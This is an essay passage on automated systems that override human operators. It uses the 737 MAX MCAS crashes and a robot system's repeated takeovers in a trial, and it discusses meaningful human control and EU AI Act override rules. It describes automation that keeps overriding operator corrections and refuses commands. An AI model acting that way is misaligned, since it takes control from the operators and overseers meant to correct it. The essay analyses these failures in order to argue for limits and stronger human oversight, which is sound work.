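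On 29 October 2018, an automatic system acting on a faulty sensor reading repeatedly pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 after it left Jakarta. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports that the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. In about the last six minutes, the system pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly. All 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor had not been calibrated properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

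On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. This time the sensors differed by 59 degrees.

The cycle resembles the repeated takeovers by EMICS in the Birmingham trial. Neither system took into account that a person had just reversed its action. Suppose that one high reading in 1,000 is false, and that pilots are five times as likely to reverse MCAS when the reading is false. If the reversals were independent evidence, five of them would raise the probability of a false reading to about 76%. They are not really independent, so 76% is too high, but more than 20 in a row should still raise the probability somewhat. The second sensor was also available throughout.

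Formally, the pilots had the final say. Two switches in the cockpit could disconnect the motor that moved the stabilizer. On the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft, a different crew had the same problem, used these switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew apparently used them too, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

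Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and deal with it promptly. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement without the false sensor reading that caused it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the reading set off. These included warnings about airspeed and altitude, and a control column that shook to warn of a stall. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently than Boeing had assumed.

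Investigators disagreed about other parts of the Ethiopian accident. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off part of the sensor, and criticized the Ethiopian report for omitting its evidence. The French investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of how the crew performed.

The changes to the aircraft suggest some rules for robots that refuse commands. The last column of the table applies each change to a robot.

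| Problem with MCAS | Change to the 737 MAX | Equivalent for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate it | The software compares both sensors | Check a refusal against a second source |
| It reset after each pilot correction | It can act only once until the angle returns to normal | Don't repeat a refusal the operator has rejected unless the situation changes |
| Each action moved the stabilizer further | It must leave pilots enough control to hold the nose up | Limit the total effect of the software's corrections |
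| Safety depended on quick action by the pilots | A failure of this kind no longer requires a quick response | Don't rely on the operator to diagnose a fault in seconds |

The accidents are strong evidence against automation that can repeat its actions without limit, but weaker evidence against automatic intervention in general, because accident reports, like Tesla's crash reports, leave out interventions that went well.

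### Meaningful human control

The 737 MAX pilots were present, trained and able to switch the system off, but it would be odd to say they were in control. Philosophers and lawyers call what was missing "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

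A robot that drives away from a hazard sign while its operator is reading fails the first condition. A robot that obeys every command may fail it too, since an accidentally knocked joystick doesn't express anybody's reasons. A good safety filter could therefore increase meaningful control, even though it reduces the operator's direct control. The second condition is harder to meet. If a filter softens a command and the robot still hits someone, responsibility may lie with the operator, the designer who chose the limit or the employer who assigned an untrained driver.

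Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues argue in *Let Me Take Over* (2021) that human oversight requires more than having a person present. They propose variable autonomy as a better approach, because the system can give control to a person when that person's judgement matters. They argue that this can support accountability, responsibility and transparency. For this to work, the operator also has to know why control changed, and EMICS did not announce the reason.

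*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents of any kind do little good by passing a decision to a person who lacks the time, context or expertise to make it, and that constant requests for approval are a burden. A robot that refuses a command and hands the problem back to its operator therefore does not necessarily make anyone safer.

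European law favors human control, with some qualifications. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of over-relying on it, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The overseer must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.

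It isn't obvious what this means for a safety filter. If the AI's output is a reduced speed, the right to override it might let the operator restore full speed, which would defeat the filter's purpose. The words "appropriate and proportionate" probably allow a limit that the operator can't remove, especially if the operator can always stop the robot. A simple fixed speed limit may not count as AI.

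Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Not every remotely operated robot will count as high-risk, so the right to override will depend partly on what the robot is for.
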